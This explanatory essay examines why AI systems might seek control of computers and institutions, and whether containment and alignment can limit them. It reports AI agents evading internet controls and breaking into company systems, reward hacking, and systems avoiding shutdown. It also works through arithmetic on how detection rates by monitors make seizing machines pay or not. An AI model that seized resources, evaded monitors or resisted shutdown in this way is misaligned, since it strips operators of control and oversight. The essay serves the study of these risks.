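# Why AI systems might try to take over computing systems and institutions, and whether containment can limit them

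## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it, have long argued that a capable AI system would tend to seek control of computers, money and organisations. Almost any task goes better with more computing power, more accounts to act through and fewer people able to interfere. A system that is good at finding ways to succeed may therefore conclude that taking control would help, even when its task is harmless. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, traces the worry about losing control of machines back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who were writing when computers were new.

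*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) illustrates the claim with a thought experiment about a system whose only objective is a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. The system would start by running and jumping. But human players have already used bugs in the game to skip levels and to set the score to the largest number its memory can hold, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. A system that had gained so much from bugs in the game might look for more of them in the computer running the game, and from there find the internet and other copies of the game with low scores. Babcock and his co-authors acknowledge that the result could be harmless. Still, controlling servers would raise the system's score, even though its objective doesn't mention them.

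Instrumental convergence is the general thesis that the same instrumental goals (those a system pursues as a means) are useful for very different final goals (those it pursues for their own sake).

### What "tempted" means

In this report, an AI system is "tempted" to take over when a plan that involves taking over scores better than the alternatives by whatever standard the system uses to choose between plans. The word doesn't imply that the system feels anything, as a tempted person would.

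That definition draws on the account of planning in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A planning system has a model of the world that represents what its actions would lead to, and it chooses actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. A system counts if it fits this description closely enough for people to predict its behaviour that way, even if it contains no explicit list of goals or formula that it maximises. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, counts as a planning system, but a thermostat does not.

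AlphaGo, however, could not plan a takeover, because it models only the game of Go. A system also needs what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. Its model of the world must be good enough to answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could, and it must regularly use the answers when it plans. None of this requires the system to have an inner life. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities, including deception, solely by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

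As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system can do a job with the machines it has and succeed 60% of the time, or first take over extra machines and succeed 90% of the time. If the system's standard counts only success, the takeover plan scores higher, 0.9 to 0.6. If the standard also subtracts a penalty, *c*, for using machines without permission, the takeover plan scores 0.9 − *c*, which is worse than 0.6 whenever *c* is above 0.3. Good barriers can also make the takeover plan score lower, even without a penalty. Suppose the attempt to seize the machines works only with probability *q*, and the operators stop the whole job if it fails. The plan then scores 0.9*q*, which is worse than 0.6 when *q* is below two thirds.

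The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an everyday example of the large penalty. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Power can therefore be useful to an agent without tempting it in the sense defined here. Showing that AI systems will be tempted requires showing how they weigh the usefulness of power against everything else that affects their choices.

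An AI system can also be tempted without rebelling against the people who gave it a task. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems during a test, and headlines called them "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejected the word. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, though it did so by cheating.

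### How reward shapes a model

Such a standard would come from training, rather than from rules that programmers write down. A modern AI model is a large network of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what it does. In the first stage of training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. After this stage, the model has broad knowledge but not yet much tendency to do what a user asks.

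Much of that comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or carries out a task, and the developers' software gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The algorithm then changes the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sometimes the score reflects which of several answers people preferred. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Repeated many times, this process is very effective at training the model to score well, but the resulting behaviour matches the developers' intention only as far as the score captures it.

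A reward may be a poor measure of what the designers want. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of dry tomatoes it could see low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe another example, in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct but did not make its answers more accurate.

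An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a well-designed reward. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical rewards during training, so the rewards did not distinguish between the two goals.

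Both failures are forms of misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. The mismatch need not be sinister. Thorstad points out that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. He also objects that many well-known examples come from very simple systems and involve far less misalignment than a catastrophe would require.

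### Agents, credentials and sandboxes

A model by itself turns an input into an output, for instance a question into a paragraph. To make an AI agent, developers surround the model with software, known as scaffolding, and connect it to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. The model then outputs an instruction, like opening a web page or running a command. The scaffolding carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next instruction. This loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. An agent can also delegate parts of the work to other agents.

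How much harm an agent could do depends heavily on where people deploy it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish its access (the channels through which it can affect the world) from its permissions (the actions it has authority to take, such as running code, opening accounts or moving money). Computers enforce permissions largely through credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, which are meant to show who is making a request. A computer accepts a valid credential no matter who uses it.

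Power-seeking here means acquiring access, resources or influence, or resisting limits, beyond what the assigned task needs and permits. For example, a bookkeeping agent might have permission to read a firm's invoices but not to pay them. If it found the finance director's credential in a shared folder and used it to make a payment, the bank's computer might well treat the payment as the director's own. The agent would have gained the ability to make payments without the authority to do so. Security engineers try to prevent this with the principle of least privilege, which gives every program only the access its job requires.

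A sandbox applies the same idea to a program's whole environment. It is a restricted computing environment, usually separated from everything else by software, for running programs that people do not fully trust. Some sandboxes list the files and other resources a program may use and block the rest. Others run the program in a virtual machine, a computer simulated inside a real one. Developers test AI agents in sandboxes to keep the agents' actions from affecting anything outside. The software that separates a sandbox can have flaws, though, and Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that people were still finding them in the leading products.

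### Four kinds of event

Discussions of AI takeover slide easily between events that differ greatly in scale and in how much evidence there is for them.

The most familiar kind of AI failure is an ordinary software fault. Carlsmith gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market that loses money because it wrongly predicts that a share will rise. The system was working towards its designers' goal but did so badly. He compares this kind of fault to an employee giving a poor presentation, and misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company. The difference matters most after the harm is done, because a misaligned system might work against the people trying to repair the damage. The damage from a fault or a nuclear accident does not, though it may be terrible and hard to clean up.

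An AI system takes over a computing system when it gains control of machines, accounts or networks that it isn't authorised to control. The July 2026 break-in is an example. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that its models had got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broken into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It described the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve a test.

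A takeover of an institution means gaining effective control of its decisions, money or enforcement, and it need not involve hacking. For example, a company might let an AI agent choose suppliers, approve payments and write the only reports its directors read. After a few years, the directors might sign whatever they receive because they can no longer check it. They would have handed effective control to the agent themselves, while keeping all their formal powers. Bengio and colleagues call the society-wide version of this "passive" loss of control, which comes from over-reliance on AI, and distinguish it from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. People might also give up control all at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems among the ways loss of control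 could happen.

Carlsmith uses "the permanent disempowerment of humanity" to mean that the combined power-seeking of AI systems has left practically all humans without power for good. For example, AI systems might run the power grids, factories and armies for their own ends, with no government or alliance able to take back control. He mentions a common comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, and finds it suggestive but "far from airtight", partly because chimpanzees had no say in how humans developed, while people can steer much of how AI develops.

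Nobody has observed anything of this kind, and estimates of its likelihood are personal judgements. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether such outcomes are plausible. Relating a break-in at one company to these estimates would require many further assumptions about how much control a system would go on to seek and whether anyone could stop it.

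### Alignment, containment and shutdown

According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems can escape human control only if they have the capability to undermine it, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Capability is what a system can do, while propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes propensity as "how often and why" systems use such capabilities.

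Alignment works on propensity by trying to shape what a system pursues, so that the bookkeeping agent would leave the director's credential alone even if it were in plain view. In the arithmetic of the two plans, alignment raises the penalty *c*. It is hard to know whether alignment has worked, because developers cannot simply read a model's goals off its weights. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems.

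Containment reduces a system's opportunity to take over by setting technical limits on what it can reach and affect. For example, a credential is stored where the agent has no access to it, or the payment system refuses the agent's requests. These limits lower *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The main advantage of containment is that it should work whatever the system pursues. This matters because, as Babcock and colleagues observe, testing is the main way to find out what a new system is inclined to do, and the test may itself be dangerous. But an agent that can reach nothing can do hardly any work, so the containment of a useful agent is never complete.

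Shutdown means stopping the system once something has gone wrong. This works for most software, but Babcock and colleagues argue that a system that understands its situation could find ways to avoid being switched off. Even if the system doesn't resist, the operator has to notice the problem in time and be able to turn off every machine the system is running on. If copies are running elsewhere without anyone's knowledge (a rogue deployment), the operator can't shut them down. Shutdown therefore depends on containment having held until then.

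Two questions remain open. The first is whether capable systems, trained the way developers actually train them, choose plans that involve taking control, and how often. The second is whether containment can hold the systems that do, including those better at finding flaws than the people who built the containment. Modest barriers may be enough if the tendency to choose such plans is rare and weak, at least while few agents are running, but if it is common, much depends on how good the barriers are.

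## Why more computing power and access help with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would show the same few tendencies, regardless of their design or the goals people gave them. He called them drives, meaning only that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 presentation of the paper, is a robot that only plays chess.

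A robot whose goal is to win chess games can't win any while it is switched off, so plans that keep it running score better than plans that let someone unplug it. It also needs computing power to work out its moves. Money would help too, as Omohundro added in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), because it could pay for chess books and tutors. The robot could get computing power by breaking into computers and money by robbing banks, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid either crime.

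Omohundro had another reason to expect such systems to improve themselves. The robot only has to find a faster way of searching for good moves once to benefit in every later game, so it gains most by finding it early. But a change that accidentally altered the robot's goal would also affect every later game. Omohundro therefore expected capable systems to work out exactly what their goals are, write them down as a utility function (a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is), and protect that function from change.

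In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this reasoning into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue instrumental goals that help with many different final goals. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting grains of sand. If both are right, a very intelligent system might have a goal that no person would share, but people could still predict some of what it would do.

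Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He noted that few people feel an urge to file a tax return, but filing one keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with nearly all their other goals. He listed five instrumental goals of this kind and explained why each might sometimes not apply.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When the reason is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | A system that still exists can keep working towards its goal | The goal does not extend far into the future, or a copy can carry on |
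| Keeping its final goals | A later version with other goals would stop working towards the present ones | Other agents will make deals only if it adopts goals they can trust |
| Better thinking and more knowledge | Better decisions make success more likely | Reliable advice is available, or the improvement costs too much |
| Better technology | The same materials and energy produce more | Developing it and learning to use it cost too much |
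| More resources | They allow larger projects, backups and defences | Taking them is expensive, or rivals already hold them |

Even intelligence isn't always worth having. Bostrom points out that a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom also assumed less about agents than Omohundro did. Omohundro expected advanced systems to become increasingly consistent, because inconsistency is wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and be no better off by their own standard. Bostrom replied to such arguments that an agent has little to lose from inconsistent beliefs if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. The case for instrumental convergence still holds despite this objection, because even a system that compares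 plans only roughly by their likely results would rank a plan with more computers higher.

A system could also get resources honestly, by buying them or asking for them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites Waser and Hall, who expected very capable systems to behave ethically because cooperation and trade also help with almost any goal. In the paper's own model, an agent trades only while trade brings it more than it could get by force or other means. If this model is right, honest dealing depends on how well people protect what they own, unless the agent also values honesty or other people's interests for their own sake.

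### What computing power buys

More computing power helps an AI system with almost any goal because the system runs on it. With more, it can run faster, run as more copies and spend longer on its plans. Most resources suit some goals better than others. Steel, for example, is much more useful to a shipbuilder than to a translator.

A project at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, shows how much work many copies of an AI can do at once. A team of AI agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers, in a form that a computer can check step by step. Anthropic reports that the team finished in a little under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that models write in. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a single copy would have needed almost two years to write that much.

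Copies also help when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds 5% of the time. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, and with 60 it is 95%. But copies of the same model aren't really independent, because they tend to miss the same things. Many attempts are also useful only if there is a way to pick out the one that worked, which a computer can do for a formal proof but not for a business plan.

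Extra computing power can also improve a system's plans by letting it consider more of them and follow each one further ahead, as a chess program does. Better planning helps with every other task, including getting more computing power. *Instrumental Convergence*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies this to systems far more capable than people. It adds that such a system would prefer faster plans, other things being equal, because they leave less time for something to go wrong.

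These benefits have limits. If a tenth of the time a job takes is spent on steps that nothing can speed up, such as waiting for a laboratory result, even unlimited machines can't make the whole job more than ten times faster.

Access to accounts and files is useful for similar reasons. A single password may give access to machines, money and information, and using it may cost far less than buying what it protects. In standard models of decision-making, information never makes an agent worse off, because the agent can ignore whatever it doesn't need. Bostrom warns that these models are idealised, and that gathering information takes time and effort. For a software agent already connected to a network, though, opening one more folder may take a fraction of a second. When access takes so little time, even a small chance that it will help can make it worth having.

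### Minsky's thought experiment and the 2026 proof

According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis would hurt nobody, but when Minsky made his remark, no one knew how long a proof might be or how much searching it would take to find one. A system whose only goal was to find a proof would therefore always have had some reason to get more computers.

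On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By his account, he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives its length as more than 250,000 pages. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean community announced that it had "full confidence" in the proof (Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

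Solving the problem in Minsky's story therefore didn't require the Earth's resources. Alpöge and Claude had enough computing power, so seizing more would have gained them little. Minsky's machine starts with too little, and it works alone towards a single goal, whereas Alpöge chose the direction of the search. The proof shows that the hardest problems don't necessarily require extraordinary resources. It is much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it worked alone and ran short of computing power.

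An attempt a few months earlier comes closer to testing that, because it failed. Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated the checking to 60 other copies of itself, while the staff did little more than encourage it. It got a partial result, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

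Instrumental convergence predicts that a system will have a stronger motive to get more machines when its permitted ones haven't been enough, but this attempt ended with a request for review. More machines might not have helped. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that he saw no way for any of these approaches to deal with the hypothesis itself. A system that had reached the same view would have had little reason to run them on a larger scale, though it could still have used more computing power to look for other approaches.

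Neither case refutes the thesis, which is about many goals and many situations. *If Anyone Builds It* compares instrumental goals to refuelling, which almost every driver has to do eventually, wherever they are going. A driver who makes a short trip on a full tank isn't a counterexample. But if we treat every well-behaved system like that driver, no evidence could count against the thesis. A fair test would give systems many tasks, including some they can't complete with the resources they have, and count how often they try to take more.

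### When seizing machines pays

The strength of the motive depends on how much the extra machines would help and how likely the operators are to detect the seizure. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a task succeeds with probability 0.6 on the allotted machines and 0.9 with seized ones. If the operators detect a seizure with probability *d*, and detection means failure, the probability of success with seized machines falls to 0.9(1 − *d*). Seizing them therefore improves the chance of success only when *d* is below 1/3.

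If operators catch 40% of attempts, seizing more computing power would be a bad plan even for a system with no scruples. If they catch only 10%, seizing it scores 0.81 and is clearly the better plan.

The penalty *c* represents an aversion to breaking limits that counts whether or not anyone notices. With *d* at 0.1, seizing scores 0.81 − *c*, so the aversion deters it only if *c* is more than 0.21. Breaking the limits therefore has to count as more than a fifth as bad as success is good. A penalty that applies only after detection would have to be ten times larger, above 2.1, because the system would expect to incur it only one time in ten.

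The result changes if the task is impossible by permitted means, perhaps because somebody set it up wrongly. Staying within the limits then scores 0, so without any aversion, seizing is better unless detection is certain. With *d* at 0.1, the aversion needed to deter seizing rises from 0.21 to 0.81. A system with an aversion of 0.25 would respect its limits on the original task but break them on this one. Operators would have to catch more than 72% of attempts to deter it. Good behaviour on tasks that a system can complete within its limits is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when a task is impossible.

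Part of the problem is that an honest report of failure scores zero. If the standard gave 0.5 for correctly reporting that the task was impossible, an aversion just above 0.31 would be enough.

The same arithmetic shows what people can do to weaken the motive:

- **Reduce the gain.** If the allotted machines were good enough for an 85% chance of success, seizing would be the worse plan at *d* = 0.1, even without any aversion. Letting the system ask for more machines can have a similar effect. If asking costs nothing and the operators agree more than 70% of the time, asking scores better than seizing.
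- **Raise the chance of detection.** What deters a system is its own estimate of *d*. A monitor that is missing from the system's model of the world may stop a seizure, but it won't discourage the attempt.
- **Remove the option.** If the system has no means of reaching the other machines, there is no seizure plan that could work. This is a job for containment.
- **Strengthen the aversion.** Alignment has to make the aversion large enough for the most tempting situation the system will meet, which may be much more tempting than the average one.

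### Whether a modest goal removes the motive

Most tasks that people give AI systems are much smaller than proving the Riemann hypothesis, and they have an end. A system with a small enough task would seem to have no use for a data centre.

Bostrom disagreed, using the example of a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points of certainty, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so a system with no other goal always has a use for more resources.

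A small task can also give a system a reason to avoid being switched off. An article in Scientific American uses the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

The paperclip argument works only if the system can run extra checks without giving up anything it values, a condition Bostrom himself included. Suppose instead that each check means giving up something the system values as much as 0.05 percentage points of certainty. The system would then stop after two checks, because the third wouldn't add enough certainty to be worthwhile.

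Effort, risk and lack of permission can all count against a plan in this way. A person who asks for coffee normally wants it without much trouble and without a break-in at the café. A system that had learned what the person meant would count a break-in as a failure, even if it got the coffee. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a more direct example, a system with the goal of using as few resources as possible. Omohundro allowed for such goals when he defined drives as tendencies that could be counteracted. In 2013 he recommended building systems with cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement.

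Some of these deterrents are more dependable than others. Acquiring resources may take less effort as systems become more capable. Bostrom argued that advanced technology could make resources so easy to acquire that even a tiny benefit would justify getting more. A system that cared only about its home planet might still gather resources from elsewhere to build defences for it. A requirement to have permission doesn't weaken in the same way, because better technology doesn't make an unauthorised act authorised.

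The penalty for using computing power also has to cover work that a system passes to others, or the system can reduce the penalty by delegating. Omohundro raised a similar problem in his 2008 talk. He imagined designers giving a system a revulsion against changing its own code, and suggested that it might build another agent to do the forbidden computations. He said there were "a million ways to get around constraints". This is a serious objection to a narrowly defined aversion but a much weaker one to a broad aversion, because a system that counts any unauthorised seizure on its behalf as bad gains nothing by getting another agent to do the seizing.

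A time limit removes only some motives. If a task ends at five o'clock and the system's goals don't extend past then, it has no reason to make sure it is still running at six. But it does have a reason to keep running until five, and to take anything that would help before then.

Designers might try to build a system that accepts any plan that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. In the example with seized machines, if good enough means a 50% chance of success, both plans qualify, and the system has no reason to prefer or reject the seizure. If the user insists on an 80% chance, only the seizure qualifies, unless the system also counts permission as part of the task.

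## What the mathematical results on power prove

Bostrom's thesis is about most goals, but he didn't count goals to support it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Some researchers expected intelligent machines to seek power, while others thought this expectation came from imagining machines as people. Turner and colleagues asked whether an agent with no human-like urges would seek power purely because of the choices open to it.

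### An agent that never makes mistakes

The proofs use a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning. In this model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states. In a board game, for example, a state would be the position of every piece. The agent picks an action, which leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward for every step it spends there.

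The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much less later rewards count. A reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ times its full value, so a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.9, and about 90% as much when γ = 0.99.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total of discounted reward. The agent in the theorems always follows an optimal policy, sees everything in its world and knows how that world works. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents usually see only part of their surroundings, and that training rarely produces an optimal policy.

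### A formula for power

Philosophers often describe power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for the power an agent has in a state *s*:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- V*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted reward that the agent can expect from *s* onwards, if its reward function is R. It measures how well the agent could do at one particular goal.
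- R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it starts.
- E takes the average over many possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. This turns success at one goal into the ability to achieve a range of goals.
- (1 − γ)/γ converts a total into an average. The weights on future steps are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by that sum gives the average reward per future step. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

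Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in a shutdown state collects that state's reward forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. With a choice of *n* states, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1).

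The gains shrink quickly. The second option adds about 0.17 to the agent's power, but the hundredth adds only about 0.0001. With rewards spread like this, an agent that already has many options would have little reason to take a risk to gain another.

A state's power also depends on which reward functions are in the average. If all of them rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power.

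### The two theorems

Turner and colleagues handled this by comparing states across permutations of a reward function. This is like writing the function's numbers on cards, one for each state, and dealing the cards out again in every possible order. Each deal is a new goal made from the same numbers. In the theorems, something holds for "most" permutations if at least as many deals favour it as go against it.

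One theorem is that a state with more options than another has at least as much power, for most permutations. A state has more options than another if, after we relabel the states, the futures available from it include all those available from the other.

The other theorem is about an agent choosing between two branches, where the futures down one include a copy of all those down the other. If the agent can reach the states on a branch only by taking that branch now, then taking the branch with more options is optimal for most permutations.

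The proofs work by pairing goals, where a goal is an assignment of rewards to outcomes. If a goal makes the smaller branch better, swapping the rewards between that branch and its copy in the larger branch produces a goal that makes the larger branch better. No two goals have the same partner, so at least as many goals favor the larger branch as favor the smaller one.

Turner and colleagues show that an optimal agent doesn't always seek power, even though power is the ability to get reward. In one of their examples, going north gives the agent a power of 3/4 and going north-east gives it 2/3, yet north-east is the better move with probability 2/3. Going north keeps an extra destination open, but for most goals that destination isn't the best one, and the trip north is a detour.

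A related result applies to shutdown when agents care only about their average reward in the long run. Such an agent tends not to stay for ever in any particular state if it could settle in others instead. The agent can't leave the shutdown state, so it tends to avoid entering it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make dodging the nearby ghost better than dying at once, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

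By the same result, a robot that could stand idle in the middle of a room tends not to stay on that exact spot forever. The only feature of shutdown that matters to the result is that the agent can't leave it, because any single ending is unlikely to be the best of many.

### A choice between four endings

A small example shows how the counting works. Suppose an agent cares only about the state it ends up in. It can shut down, or it can keep running and later choose one of three other end states. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the rewards for the four end states independently from one distribution, with no ties.

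Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4 and the agent avoids it with probability 3/4. Counting permutations gives the same answer, since six of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to four endings put the highest reward on shutdown.

The agent doesn't have to dislike shutdown for this to happen. On average, shutdown is worth exactly as much as each of the other three endings. The agent usually chooses another ending because it compares shutdown with the best of the other three.

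The 3/4 probability applies when avoiding shutdown carries no penalty. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and avoiding shutdown reduces the reward by *c*, the probability falls to 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4. It is about 50% when *c* is 0.25 and about 27% when *c* is 0.5. The same formula applies if there is no penalty but training has raised the reward for shutdown by *c*. Even a moderate penalty or moderately successful training can therefore outweigh the advantage of having more options.

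The probability also describes our uncertainty about which goal the agent has, not randomness in how it acts. For example, an agent that gets its highest reward from shutting down will shut down every time.

### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that the counting is too easy to manipulate. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent does something like counting sheep. An agent that enters can move freely between these states but can never leave the network.

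In the four-ending case, suppose we replace shutdown with nine harmless endings. There are now twelve endings, each equally likely to be the best, so the agent chooses a harmless one with probability 9/12, or 3/4. It is now as likely to disable itself as it was to avoid shutdown, by the same reasoning.

Thorstad argues that either response is a problem for the theorems. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers can easily remove the threat by offering them one. If a sophisticated agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

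I find the second response more plausible, but the nine endings gain their advantage only if their rewards vary independently. If they all have the same reward, they count as one ending, and the harmless region is best with probability 1/4 again. The answer depends on how finely we divide the world into states and which differences between them matter to the agent.

A defender of the theorems could say that the things an agent might do if it carries on differ more from one another than the ways of counting sheep do. That seems reasonable for many goals, but it assumes something about what agents care about, and the counting argument was supposed to work without such an assumption.

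### Why avoiding shutdown isn't the same as taking over

Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents", but don't prove it. They add they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from others.

Their definition leaves this open because it measures how well an agent could achieve its own goals. An agent that wanted to save whales would gain power in this sense by getting better at saving whales. Whether a gain in power was bad for people would depend on the agent's goals and how it pursued them.

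A person can have some kinds of power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings just by making a suggestion. They all have complete power over the pizza at once. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way. An agent that wants to keep running has this kind of conflict with operators who want to turn it off, but only over whether it runs.

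### Counting goals that the agent doesn't have

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about a particular agent by permuting its goals. An agent that strongly prefers shutdown will act on that preference, even if most permutations of its values would have made it prefer something else.

He compares this with a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Suppose the person values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping is the best choice in only six of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, the same fraction as for shutdown in the four-ending case, but nobody would conclude that the person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would lower the fraction without making the person more dangerous.

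The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled values. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely for a system that is good at learning values and has had reasonable, if imperfect, training. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this point, noting that some permutations are more likely than others because designers try to specify good reward functions. But they warned that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

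This is a strong objection to using 3/4 as a forecast. It is weaker where training leaves a goal undetermined. For example, the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual spot instead of to the coin learned the wrong goal without anyone shuffling its values.

### When "more power" has no clear meaning

Tarsney tried to find a more general version of the claim. His agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events, and picks whatever gives it the highest expected utility over final outcomes. He doesn't assume discounting or rewards at every step.

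Three assumptions represent ignorance about the agent's goals: swapping utilities between outcomes does not change the probabilities, no range of possible goals has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. In this setting, a position gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes.

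Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there. He suggests that money, energy and computing power may come close to extending an agent's options in this way, but says the comparison involves a good deal of idealisation.

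Survival fits the weaker condition. A destroyed agent can no longer act, and a surviving agent can usually produce the same result by choosing not to act, but it can also produce other results.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and there may be no answer to which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with random goals. His proof compares two positions with the same ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

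| What the agent wants | Expected utility if it can rule out an outcome | Expected utility if it can boost an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one terrible outcome; the rest are equally good | 1 | 11/12 |
| To get one wonderful outcome; the rest are worthless | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule something out, while one that is hard to please prefers the boost. We can't tell which position a random agent would choose without knowing more about how it got its goals.

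The exception is an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power. If it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, it could do almost as well as possible by any standard, so the trade-offs nearly disappear. Tarsney expects most agents with that chance to be tempted by it, unless their prospects are already very good or seeking such power has very serious downsides. He thinks the convergence result may not help much in predicting what agents do in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for that much control.

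The strength of the argument therefore depends partly on the agent's environment. Barriers that put near-absolute power out of reach block attempts to take it, and they also leave the agent with ordinary choices that involve trade-offs, where predicting what it will do requires knowing its goals.

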